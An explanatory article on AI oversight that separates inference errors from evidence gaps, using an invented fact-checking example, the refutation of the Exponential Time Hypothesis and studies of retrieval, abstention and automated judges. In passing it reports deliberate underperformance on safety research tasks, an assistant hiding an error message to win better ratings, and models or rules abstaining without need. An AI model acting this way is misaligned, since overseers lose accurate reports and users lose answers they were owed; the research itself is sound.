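# Telling faulty reasoning apart from missing evidence in AI oversight

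## Two ways an answer can be wrong, and what an overseer sees

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces before people rely on it or use it to train further systems. The overseer can be a person or another model, and individual studies also use the terms judge, monitor or verifier. Checking gets harder as the problems get harder. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that even domain experts often struggle to verify an AI-generated solution.

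An overseer can find that an answer is wrong without knowing why. The system may have had everything it needed and reasoned badly, or it may have reasoned well from incomplete or false material. The overseer's own verdict can be wrong for the same reasons.

### What logic already separates

Logicians have long distinguished these two failures. A deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates the difference with an argument that all toasters are gold, that everything gold is a time-travel device, and that all toasters are therefore time-travel devices. This argument is valid but unsound, because its premises are false. Establishing that an argument is sound therefore requires checking both its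 reasoning and its premises.

In AI oversight, an *inference error* is a wrong conclusion that a model or person reaches from inputs that were enough to reach the right one. An *evidence gap* exists when the inputs are not enough to determine the correct answer, because something needed is missing, false or contradictory.

The comparison with logic is loose. A textbook unsound argument has a false premise, while an evidence gap is often a missing premise. Most everyday reasoning is also not strictly deductive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes a good argument as one with acceptable premises and a conclusion that follows from them, where "follows" can mean that the premises make the conclusion likely or plausible. The two tests, whether the premises are acceptable and whether the conclusion follows, therefore still apply to reasoning that isn't deductive.

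### The founder of Acme

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, constructed an example small enough to show every combination. An automated fact-checker has to assess the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. It needs three passages:

- Mira founded Acme.
- Mira was born in Alder.
- Alder is a city in France.

The paper uses the example to explain how a search for evidence proceeds. The variations below keep the example's passages but change who has them and what they conclude.

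Suppose first that the model lacks the third passage. This could easily happen, because the passage shares no content word with the claim except the country's name, and a search on the claim's words may miss it. The model then has a *model-side gap*, meaning an evidence gap in what the answering model had. Its best response is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or returning "not enough information". A scorer who expects "supported" will mark that as an error, though the model made no mistake with the evidence it had. A false passage does more damage than a missing one. If the only source on Alder wrongly places it in Belgium, a model that trusts the source will answer "refuted" by a valid argument, much like the one about the toasters.

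A model might have only the first two passages and answer "supported" without mentioning where Alder is. As written, its argument is invalid. But people often leave premises unstated, and informal logicians routinely fill them in before assessing an argument. Adding "Alder is in France" makes this one valid. An overseer cannot tell from the written answer whether the model knew that fact from its training, guessed it or never noticed that it needed it. This is why the definitions refer to the inputs a model had rather than the premises it wrote down. It can also make them awkward to apply to language models, whose inputs arguably include whatever they absorbed in training.

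If the model has all three passages and still answers "refuted", perhaps because it took Alder for a person, it has made an inference error, and no further document would have helped. Pavlíček and colleagues report a real case that fits the word "inference" only loosely. The claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The fact-checker retrieved a sentence to the contrary, and the judging model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" in the verdict field. An automatic safeguard found no supporting passage behind that verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong, because the evidence had been complete throughout.

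An *overseer-side gap* is an evidence gap in what the overseer was shown, regardless of what the model had. Suppose the model has all three passages and correctly answers "supported", but the overseer sees only the first two. The overseer cannot confirm the answer, however well it reasons. If it rejects the answer, it raises a *false alarm*, the rejection of correct work. Ordinary engineering limits can cause such gaps. In the fact-checker that Pavlíček and colleagues studied, the judge reads at most eight passages, and a newly found passage can displace one selected in an earlier round. The component that runs the search may therefore have read a passage that never reaches the judge.

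The overseer can also have more evidence than the model. If the overseer has all three passages and the model had only two, the overseer may well attribute a wrong answer to bad reasoning, because the evidence the overseer sees is enough to answer correctly. To blame the reasoning fairly, the overseer needs to know what evidence the model had as well as the correct answer.

Some wrong answers have both causes. Suppose the model lacks the third passage and also misreads the second, so it believes Mira was born in Boston. The model didn't have enough evidence to settle the claim, but it also got Mira's birthplace wrong when its inputs established it. This is a *joint failure*. Answering "refuted" because nothing in the two passages places Alder in France is also a joint failure. Those passages were enough to show that the question was still open, but the model treated missing evidence as evidence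 against the claim.

The same faults can also produce right answers. A logic course, *Philosophy 112*, gives this argument: some ducks are birds, no birds are mammals, so no ducks are mammals. All three statements are true, but the conclusion does not follow, because the premises allow other ducks to be mammals. In the Acme example, a model would make a similar mistake if it had two passages and answered "supported" because Alder sounds French. Anyone who scores only final answers would count that answer as a success.

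Overseers can also be right by accident, when they reject a flawed solution because of a flaw it does not have. Recchia and colleagues observe that oversight research has mostly measured whether judges reach the correct yes-or-no decision, and far less often whether they find the actual problem. A judge who is accurate for bad reasons may do much worse on harder material, and researchers cannot foresee this from the accuracy figure.

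### A premise that fell in October 2026

Theoretical computer science recently produced a large, real example of valid inference from a false premise. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain simple form. There are $2^n$ possible assignments. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. Under ETH, clever methods might lower the constant, but the time would always grow exponentially.

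Nobody had proved it. The complexity theorist Bill Gasarch gave the reasons for believing it in a note from about two years earlier, which he published in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Lance Fortnow. Many people had tried and failed to beat the bound, but Gasarch did not count this as mathematical evidence. He added his own opinion and wished for a supporting theorem of the kind that backs the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP.

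Researchers built on ETH anyway, always in much the same way. Take the problem of finding a clique, a set of $k$ points in a network that all connect to one another. A researcher shows how to translate a 3-SAT formula into a clique problem without making it much larger. A fast enough clique algorithm would then solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows, so if ETH is true, no such algorithm exists. Fortnow gives the resulting theorem in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026): if ETH is true, no algorithm finds a clique of size $k$ among $n$ points in time $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$, for any computable function $f$. Trying every set of $k$ points, the obvious method, is then essentially the best one.

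On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, so no constant $c$ can satisfy the hypothesis. Anthropic released a separate refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies supplied versions of their refutations for the proof checker Lean. Timing programs on real inputs could not have exposed the false premise. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

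The conditional theorems still stand. Each has the form "if ETH, then this problem is hard", and strictly speaking, a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever comes after the "then". But with ETH false, the theorems no longer give any reason to believe their conclusions. Fortnow adds that the failure of ETH does not make those conclusions false either.

Some conclusions drawn from ETH were false, while others may still hold. ETH had ruled out algorithms running in time $2^{o(n)}$ for Vertex Cover and Independent Set, two standard network problems, but *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists both among the problems that the new results make solvable in subexponential time. ETH had also ruled out time $2^{o(k \log k)}$ for a version of the clique problem on a $k \times k$ grid. According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$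 W[1]*, nobody knows how to get the new algorithms to run that fast on general instances. That bound may well be true, but the old argument no longer supports it.

Many other conclusions have been recovered in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker conjecture from 1990. It excludes only algorithms that run in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, where $L$ is the length of the formula, and the new algorithms are not that fast. The old translations between problems still work but give slightly weaker bounds. For 3-SAT on planar formulas, ETH excluded time $2^{o(\sqrt{n})}$, while the Satisfiability Hypothesis excludes $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Brunner and colleagues changed the premise and kept the reasoning. The new premise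 is also unproved, though, and *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theorists debate whether it is reasonable.

### Matching the repair to the cause

A referee who rechecked one of those translations line by line in 2025 would have found no errors, because the translation contained none. The cause of a wrong answer therefore matters in practice, because more or better evidence fixes only evidence gaps and better reasoning fixes only inference errors.

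If the Acme model lacks the third passage, a system that checks what is missing can search for the country Alder is in. If the model already has the passage and misread it, another search, in the words of Pavlíček and colleagues, "adds cost and corrects nothing". When the evidence was easy to find, their more elaborate search procedures used two to nine times as many model calls for no consistent gain in accuracy. Improving the judge, however, will not recover a passage that the search never found.

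An overseer-side gap calls for showing the overseer more evidence and leaving the model unchanged, since the model was right. Joint failures are the easiest to misdiagnose, because fixing one cause leaves the answer wrong. The model that places Mira's birth in Boston will still answer "refuted" after it is given the missing third passage. An engineer might then conclude that missing evidence was never the problem, so a formal test of the cause has to cover both faulty reasoning and missing evidence.

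### Four methods of oversight

Researchers have developed several ways to help overseers who cannot check everything unaided, and each bears differently on the two causes.

Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018, in which two AI systems argue over a question before a less capable judge. Debate could help the judge if exposing a flaw in a false statement is often easier than verifying a true one directly. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer, right or wrong. In the Acme case, a debater could show the judge the missing passage or challenge the step that rests on a misreading of it.

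*Process supervision* rewards a model for each sound step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. Developers often train a *process reward model* to score the steps, using human judgments of which steps are correct. Recchia and colleagues describe one mathematical dataset with 800,000 such labels. The method targets inference errors, but a solution can rest on a false or missing premise even when every step follows from the one before.

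A *critique model* describes in ordinary language the flaws it finds in another model's work, and a person or another model evaluates the critique. In 2022 experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw such critiques alongside summaries found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. The critiques covered both inaccuracies and important missing information.

A *reward model* gives a numerical score to a model's behaviour, and training then pushes the model towards higher scores. The reward model learns from people who compare two examples of behaviour and choose the better one. This method assumes that people choose correctly more reliably when the difference in value is larger. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when those people see only part of what the model did. In one example, an assistant whose software installation fails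 can earn a better rating by hiding the error message.

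## Tests that separate the two causes

An engineer who knows the right answers can count a system's errors, and perhaps also how many occurred when evidence was missing. But neither count measures how many errors the missing evidence caused.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, and for 300 of them it lacks evidence it needs. It gets 60% of those 300 wrong and 10% of the other 700. That makes 180 errors with an evidence gap and 70 without one, so 72% of the 250 errors occur where evidence is missing. If filling the gaps lowered the error rate on the 300 questions to 10%, the system would still get 30 of them wrong. Filling the gaps would therefore prevent 150 errors, or 60% of the total.

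In general, let $g$ be the share of questions with a gap, $e_1$ the error rate on those questions and $e_0$ the error rate on the rest. Then

$$\text{share of errors with a gap} = \frac{g e_1}{g e_1 + (1-g)e_0}, \qquad \text{share due to a gap} = \frac{g(e_1 - e_0)}{g e_1 + (1-g)e_0}.$$

The formula on the right assumes that $e_0$ would also apply to the questions with gaps. It may not, because questions that need more evidence are often harder in other ways. The wrong answers look the same whether or not it applies. If the system would get 40% of the 300 questions wrong even with full evidence, filling the gaps would prevent only 60 errors, or 24%.

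The correction can be large in real data too. In *FinRCA-Bench* (2026), a financial AI system retrieves evidence and then names a root cause. It made 95 errors after incomplete retrieval and 15 after sufficient retrieval, a ratio of more than six to one. But it was also right 254 times after incomplete retrieval and 64 times after sufficient retrieval, so the error rates were fairly close, at 27% and 19%. If sufficient retrieval always gave a 19% error rate, it would have prevented only about 29 of the 110 errors. This estimate is rough because the 19% comes from only 79 cases.

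Four kinds of test go beyond counting. Researchers can label whether the evidence was sufficient, supply the missing evidence and rerun the model, remove evidence and see whether the model detects the gap, or check whether the model had already learned the fact. A model may also underperform deliberately, as OpenAI described in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), and none of these tests is designed to detect that.

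### Labelling whether the evidence suffices

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and passes them to a language model with the question. They wanted to know whether errors arise because the model misuses the documents or because the documents don't contain enough information. By their definition, a question $Q$ with context $C$ has *sufficient context* if and only if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$.

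A labeller can judge whether the context is sufficient without knowing the correct answer. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in and the only information given is that Ali lives in Paris, the context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The labeller may chain up to four facts but may not assume a link that is missing from the context.

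"Plausible" does not mean true, so if the only source on Alder wrongly places it in Belgium, the Acme fact-checker has sufficient context by this definition despite its evidence gap. Contradictory or inconclusive material counts as insufficient. The label therefore detects missing and conflicting evidence, but not a single false document that nothing contradicts.

Joren and colleagues tested several automatic methods for labeling cases in bulk by comparing them with human labels on 115 difficult cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the human label in 93% of cases. Simply checking whether the known correct answer appeared anywhere in the context reached 81%. The researchers then used Gemini to label questions from three public datasets. It judged the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions from one of them, Musique, although these came from the part of the dataset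 that is supposed to be answerable. Either the dataset has many gaps or Gemini is less reliable on it than on the 115 test cases.

Splitting the answers by this label showed both kinds of failure. All the models did better with sufficient context, but they still made errors, usually by answering wrongly rather than abstaining. The large commercial models of 2024 handled sufficient context well, while open models such as Llama and Mistral often answered wrongly or abstained even when the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, models often guessed. Having documents seemed to make them abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and on 52% with them.

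The leading models were also right in 35–62% of the cases with insufficient context. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess correctly half the time. In others, the context held one fragment of the answer and the model supplied the rest. In a few, the rater had mislabelled the case. Joren and colleagues think most of the successes came from facts the models had learned in training.

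That result exposes the main assumption behind labelling, that the model has only the supplied context to go on. Even a perfect label shows only that an error occurred alongside a gap. In the invented example, perfect labels would give the 72% but not the 60%.

The labels are still useful for deciding when a model should abstain. A system that abstained on every insufficient context would lose the 35–62% of correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from two signals, the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate that its answer is correct. The system abstains when the predicted risk passes a threshold that its operator can set. With this method, called *selective generation*, the share of correct answers among those given rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The gains were uneven, and for Gemma on Musique, adding the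 sufficiency label was no better than using the model's confidence alone. Training smaller models to reply "I don't know" worked less well, and they still gave wrong answers to at least 31% of questions.

Later studies find the same two failures in newer models, along with more overcaution. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient, and some abstained when it was sufficient. In *CL-bench* (2026), every model, including Claude Opus 4.5, misused the context it was given in more than 60% of its failures. Researchers have also tried alternatives to a yes-or-no label for whether the evidence is sufficient. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a benchmark by Zhang and Wu that grades evidence in five levels. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) use no separate label and train a model's confidence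 to match how often it answers correctly from the available evidence, which cut the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability estimates, by up to 60%.

### Supplying the missing evidence

A more direct way to test whether missing evidence caused an error is to supply the evidence. The researcher adds it to the prompt that produced the wrong answer, changes nothing else and runs the model again. Because models can give different answers to the same prompt, the researcher also needs to rerun the original prompt as a control.

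Diehl and Lim (2026) ran this test with its control in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*. Their system reads paragraphs one at a time, then makes a fresh call to the same model to answer from the gathered text. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets whose makers had marked the paragraphs each answer needs. Of the 6,000 answers, 2,758 were wrong. The system had read every necessary paragraph in 1,510 of those cases and had missed at least one in 1,248.

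When Diehl and Lim supplied the missing paragraphs, 335 of the 1,248 answers became correct. Running the model again on unchanged evidence corrected only 17, so chance explains little of the improvement. The other 913 answers stayed wrong. Some were joint failures, and others were probably correct but worded differently from the reference, which the scoring required them to match exactly after minor clean-up. Evidence was therefore missing in 45% of all the errors, but supplying it corrected 12% of them.

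More evidence can also introduce errors. In a further experiment, the model could choose up to two extra paragraphs for any question, whether or not its answer had been wrong. This corrected 211 wrong answers but made 83 right ones wrong. A test that reruns only the wrong answers cannot detect these new errors.

Supplying evidence can also check a diagnosis made by reading a model's reasoning. In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture of a molecule or reaction and asked which visible feature explained an observed effect. A chemist read the models' written reasoning and sorted the errors into three types: misreading the picture, not knowing the relevant chemistry, and choosing the wrong feature despite having seen the right ones and known the chemistry. Three other experts agreed with the classification in 96.5% of cases. When the researchers then supplied the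 features and the chemistry, most errors of perception and knowledge disappeared, while most errors of choice remained, as they should if the chemist had sorted them correctly. Errors of choice made up 100 of the 140 mistakes by GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested.

The test assumes that the added material only fills the gap. This is doubtful when the researcher supplies only the relevant passages, because the model no longer has to pick them out. *MemTrace* (2026), a study of systems that answer from long records of past conversations, supplied the key evidence again in cases where the system had failed despite already being able to reach it. With evidence supplied directly, the answering model got 80–85% of hard questions right, compared with 0–34% for the complete systems. Most of the errors did not come from unreachable evidence, though an engineer who saw only the improvement could easily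 have concluded that they did.

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, separated finding evidence from interpreting it. They gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro documents from five datasets in which people had marked the key evidence, with 300 items from each. The model had to quote its evidence and then choose an answer. For every wrong answer, the researchers compared the quotations with the human markings and checked whether the model answered correctly when the prompt included the marked evidence. The results for GPT-4 were:

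| Dataset | Task | Missed the evidence; right when given it | Missed the evidence; still wrong when given it | Found the evidence; right when given it alone in the prompt's evidence field | Found the evidence; still wrong when given it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 5 | 10 | 9 | 17 |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 5 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| WikiAttack | Personal attacks in comments | 0 | 5 | 26 | 46 |
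| HealthFC | Health claims | 40 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Evidence Inference | Comparing treatments | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

On MultiRC, SciFact and WikiAttack, GPT-4 had identified the key evidence in most of the cases it got wrong, and so had Gemini. Elbakian and Carton attribute the errors that persisted in the marked version to misinterpretation. When the model had found the evidence but answered correctly only in the marked version, they blame confounding material that it had also quoted. HealthFC was the only dataset where they could trace most of GPT-4's errors to evidence that it had missed but could have understood.

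The model always had the whole document, so its inputs included even the evidence it "missed". By the definitions used for the Acme case, nearly all of these mistakes are inference errors, some in finding the evidence and others in interpreting it. The WikiAttack figures may also overstate how often the model found the evidence, because annotators marked evidence only in comments they considered attacks. Harmless comments therefore had no marked evidence for the model to miss.

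Models can also fail to use evidence at all. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), four small models failed 2,588 times despite receiving a passage that contained the answer. Depending on the model, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage in 61–100% of these failures.

### Removing evidence to see whether the model notices

The opposite experiment is to take a question the model can answer from a document, delete the crucial fact from the document and ask again. A model that reasons well about its evidence should now abstain. If it gives a wrong answer instead, the failure is a joint one, caused by both missing evidence and faulty reasoning.

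The intact document is an essential control, since a model that always abstained would pass the other half of the test perfectly. Models do sometimes abstain when they have enough evidence. In *Less but Sufficient* (2026), GPT-5 with reasoning switched on abstained on 32.3% of family-relationship puzzles whose context was sufficient and unambiguous, compared with 17.3% with reasoning switched off.

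Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, used both versions. They wrote short documents on subjects such as finance, law and medicine, replaced one value in each with the word "REDACTED" in brackets, and asked 14 models for that value. The models declined to answer in 96.6% of cases. With the value restored, they answered correctly in 99.2%, and they did both in 95.8%. These results are excellent, but the test was easy because the document showed where something was missing, and the missing passage about Alder would leave no such mark.

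A model's success with documents may also be a poor guide to how it handles the limits of its own knowledge. Among the same 14 models, Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on the redacted documents but tenth on questions about people, places and works that do not exist. But with so few models, Şenol and colleagues could not rule out a relationship between the two abilities.

The wording of the prompt affects what a removal test measures. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no documents. When the researchers gave it true but irrelevant passages and told it to answer only from the context, it abstained in all 147 runs. The model was following an instruction to ignore what it knew, so this result doesn't show that it can notice missing evidence on its own. An instruction to abstain also helps less when evidence is false than when it is absent. *Prompt-Based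 Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with passages that replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, and found that instructions to abstain failed.

Removal also assumes that the model needed the deleted material to answer correctly. Elbakian and Carton deleted all the human-marked evidence from their documents, and GPT-4 still chose the right answer in 53–72% of cases across datasets. Guessing accounts for part of this, since each task had only two or three possible answers, but the documents also often contained other usable evidence. In 97 of the 150 HealthFC cases where GPT-4 had failed to quote most of the marked evidence, the omission did not matter, because the model answered correctly both with and without that evidence.

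### Checking whether the model already knows

When a model answers without documents, its only evidence is what it retained from training, and nobody can look that up. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) infer what the model knows from repeated answers. They ask the same question six times, taking the model's most likely answer once and adding some randomness the other five times. They count the fact as known if all six answers are correct and as unknown if none are. They leave out facts with a mix of right and wrong answers, so their results describe only the clear cases.

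They then changed the prompts for the known facts. The mildest change added an instruction to be factual and precise, and the harshest added three other questions with wrong answers before the new question. The three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, gave wrong answers for 4–24% of the facts they knew. Even the mildest change caused errors. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be factual.

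Another instruction, to be accurate regardless of any problems in the text, corrected 9–51% of the errors made despite knowledge but no more than about 3% of those made from ignorance. This test is partly circular, because a fact counts as known only if some prompt already gets the right answer from the model. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, provides a more independent check. It altered the model's internal activity to steer it towards correct answers, which reduced errors made despite knowledge by up to 22% and errors from ignorance by less than 8%.

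For newer and larger models, ignorance explains much less. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the text that precedes it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, including two that ran in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Across the study, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

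The rule for deciding what a model knows can therefore change the diagnosis. Simhi and colleagues would exclude a fact that a model gets right in three attempts out of six. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) would count it as accessible knowledge, since one correct answer under any equivalent wording or setting is enough. The looser rule classifies more of a model's mistakes as inference errors and fewer as evidence gaps, though the model's behaviour is the same.

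Examining the model's internal activity is not a conclusive test either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that when a false answer rests on a strong association with the subject, the model's internal processing resembles its recall of true facts. A detector trained on internal activity could misclassify such an error as knowledge.

### When both causes are present

Many studies assign each failure a single cause, so they have to choose when there are two. A common rule is to blame the earliest stage that failed. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026), for example, counts a reasoning error only if the system had already found the evidence. By that rule, reasoning accounted for 63.5% of failures on one dataset of long conversations and 87.1% on another. The paper warns that the label identifies the stage that failed, not the root cause.

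The rule is simple and consistent, and it suits an engineer who has to repair stages in order. But it attributes every failure with both causes to missing evidence, so it understates faulty reasoning. In Diehl and Lim's results, all 1,248 errors with a missing paragraph would count as retrieval failures, including the 913 that remained after they supplied the paragraph.

Some joint failures are easy to overlook because the model's mistake was to answer at all. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a question about how much money a company raised in December 2018. The system had retrieved material about 2018 but nothing about fundraising, and the model gave a figure anyway. The paper lists failure to abstain as a separate error. An earliest-stage rule would record only the poor search, so an engineer might never discover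 that the model invents figures when a search fails.

Allowing several labels for each failure avoids having to choose only one. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 misused context in 76.0% of its failures and ignored context in 38.9%. One answer can do both, so the percentages add up to more than 100 and are not shares of blame. Similar problems arise in audits that trace an overseer's own mistakes stage by stage, and in rule-governed decisions where one failure spans several layers.

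Evaluators learn more by recording separately whether evidence was missing and whether supplying it corrected the answer. In the invented example, a rule that assigns each error to the earliest stage that failed would count 180 evidence failures and 70 reasoning failures. Separate records would show that the missing evidence alone corrects 150 errors, 70 need only better reasoning and 30 need both.

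## Where automated judges go wrong

Researchers can test an automated judge much as they test the model it checks, by running it with and without the evidence. They can also record what the judge received and look for the point where evidence was lost.

### Showing the judge the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran the same judges with and without the source material behind an answer. In one example, the question was how much people typically pay to build another storey onto a home. The answering system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not determine the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Without the passages, the judge had an overseer-side gap and passed an answer that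 falsely reported missing evidence.

Three judges then assessed 1,100 claims that people had marked as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565–0.587 without the document and 0.775–0.795 with it. The worst judge with the document beat the best one without it, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

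A judge that lacks evidence can flag too many correct statements as wrong. When checking news summaries without the article, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the incorrect sentences and 31% of the correct ones. When the researchers also gave it a correct summary written by a person, the share of correct sentences flagged rose to 70%. The researchers think the judge compared the two summaries and flagged whatever the human one had left out, even where the article supported it. A reference answer did help on questions with only one correct answer.

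Even with the document, the judges made many errors, so they must have misread it or the human labels must be wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes failures from both missing evidence and faulty reasoning in a judge that can search the web. Working from memory, the judge approved the claim that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, calling it a well-documented fact, and corrected itself when a search returned Johnny Depp's name. In other cases, the search returned the relevant evidence and the judge still gave the wrong verdict.

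Evidence can also get lost inside the judging system. *EVIDENT* (2026) uses a three-step judge to evaluate agents that operate graphical interfaces. In one case, the first step turned a screenshot into text but left out the details of a photograph, so the later steps could not confirm claims that the screenshot supported.

### From the search to the verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues, whose study supplied the Acme and Labor Day examples, looked for such losses at every stage of an automated fact-checker. A search retrieves candidate passages, a controller decides whether to search again, and a selection step passes up to eight passages to the judge. Validation rules can then change the judge's verdict to "not enough information" if the rest of its reply does not support the original verdict. The researchers saved the evidence at each stage and compared it with the evidence human annotators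 had marked, their standard for sufficient context.

The test covered 293 claims from three public datasets. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 draw on Wikipedia, while AVeriTeC contains real claims that fact-checking organisations have assessed. The judge was an open model with 9 billion parameters. The fact-checker first searched small collections built from the annotators' own evidence, such as 46 passages for FEVER. It then searched full collections of 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and 72,768 archived web documents. The small collections make evidence easy to find by design, which exposes errors that arise after the search.

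With the small collections, a single search delivered complete evidence to the judge for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The fact-checker still got 62 of the 228 wrong. This table shows where the evidence for the wrong answers went missing, if it did:

| What happened to the evidence | Errors, small collections | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
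| Found, but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence reached the judge | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The most common error after a successful search was an unnecessary abstention. The fact-checker returned "not enough information" for 34 claims whose correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted", although the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained in 15 of those 33 cases. In the other 18, it reached a verdict but the validation rules overturned it, and 10 of the overturned verdicts were correct.

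The most harmful rule covered claims about what someone had said. If a claim contained a verb from a list, a second model call had to confirm the speaker, the statement and the time. The rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct. For example, the judge correctly refuted a claim that Milwaukee County had declared its first coronavirus case by March 11, 2020, using a passage that reported no confirmed cases on that date. But the word "declared" triggered the rule, which withdrew the verdict. Another claim, that 35% of revenue goes to states, triggered the rule because "states" can be a verb. On AVeriTeC, the validation rules together lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% that a program would have scored by always answering "refuted".

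The Labor Day error, in which the judge's reasoning concluded "refuted" but the judge then entered "supported", accounts for five of the 18 overturned verdicts. In those five cases the rule detected a real inconsistency but could only abstain. A rule that took the verdict from the judge's assessment of each passage would have produced the correct answer in all five.

With the full collections, accuracy after a single search fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. The search explains the drop only on AVeriTeC. On the two Wikipedia datasets, the fact-checker made 27 errors on claims with evidence in both conditions, and almost all the lost accuracy came from claims labelled "not enough information". The small collections often contained nothing about the subject of these claims, so the judge abstained. The whole of Wikipedia usually has something relevant, and the judge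 used it to reach a verdict. It matched the label on 14 of these 65 claims, down from 49. Nobody checked whether the new verdicts were well founded, so some of them may reflect faulty labels rather than faulty judgement.

The fall on AVeriTeC is hard to interpret because the form of the evidence also changed, from answers written by annotators to archived web pages. For 60 of the 99 claims that cite web pages, the full collection was missing at least one cited page. But correct verdicts also fell, from 26 to 13, on the 39 claims whose cited pages were all present. The search returned passages from every cited page for only six claims, and even a passage from a cited page may not be the relevant one.

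The sample is small, and the researchers had used all 293 claims while developing the system. Chance also affects individual verdicts. When the judge received the same 293 requests a second time, it changed its verdict on 20.

### When "not enough information" is the wrong diagnosis

A verdict of "not enough information" implies that a claim couldn't be decided because evidence was missing. By the annotators' standard, this was wrong for the 33 claims with complete evidence. The problem was either a validation rule or how the judge read the evidence.

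The judge's own 15 abstentions are more debatable. In one, a passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, but the judge did not conclude that the film was not horror. In four others, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, but the judge's stated reason for abstaining was that the passages did not address the event itself. Another four needed a further step, such as dividing two stated numbers to check a percentage.

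Failing to divide two numbers is plainly an inference error. The film is less clear, because a film can belong to both genres and the annotators accepted a conclusion that the passage only makes likely. Whether the evidence was enough depends on how strict a proof the task requires. The judge's instructions could say which inferences it may make. (Claude proposed these categories of abstention and no independent reader validated them, but the split between the judge and the rules comes directly from the saved replies.)

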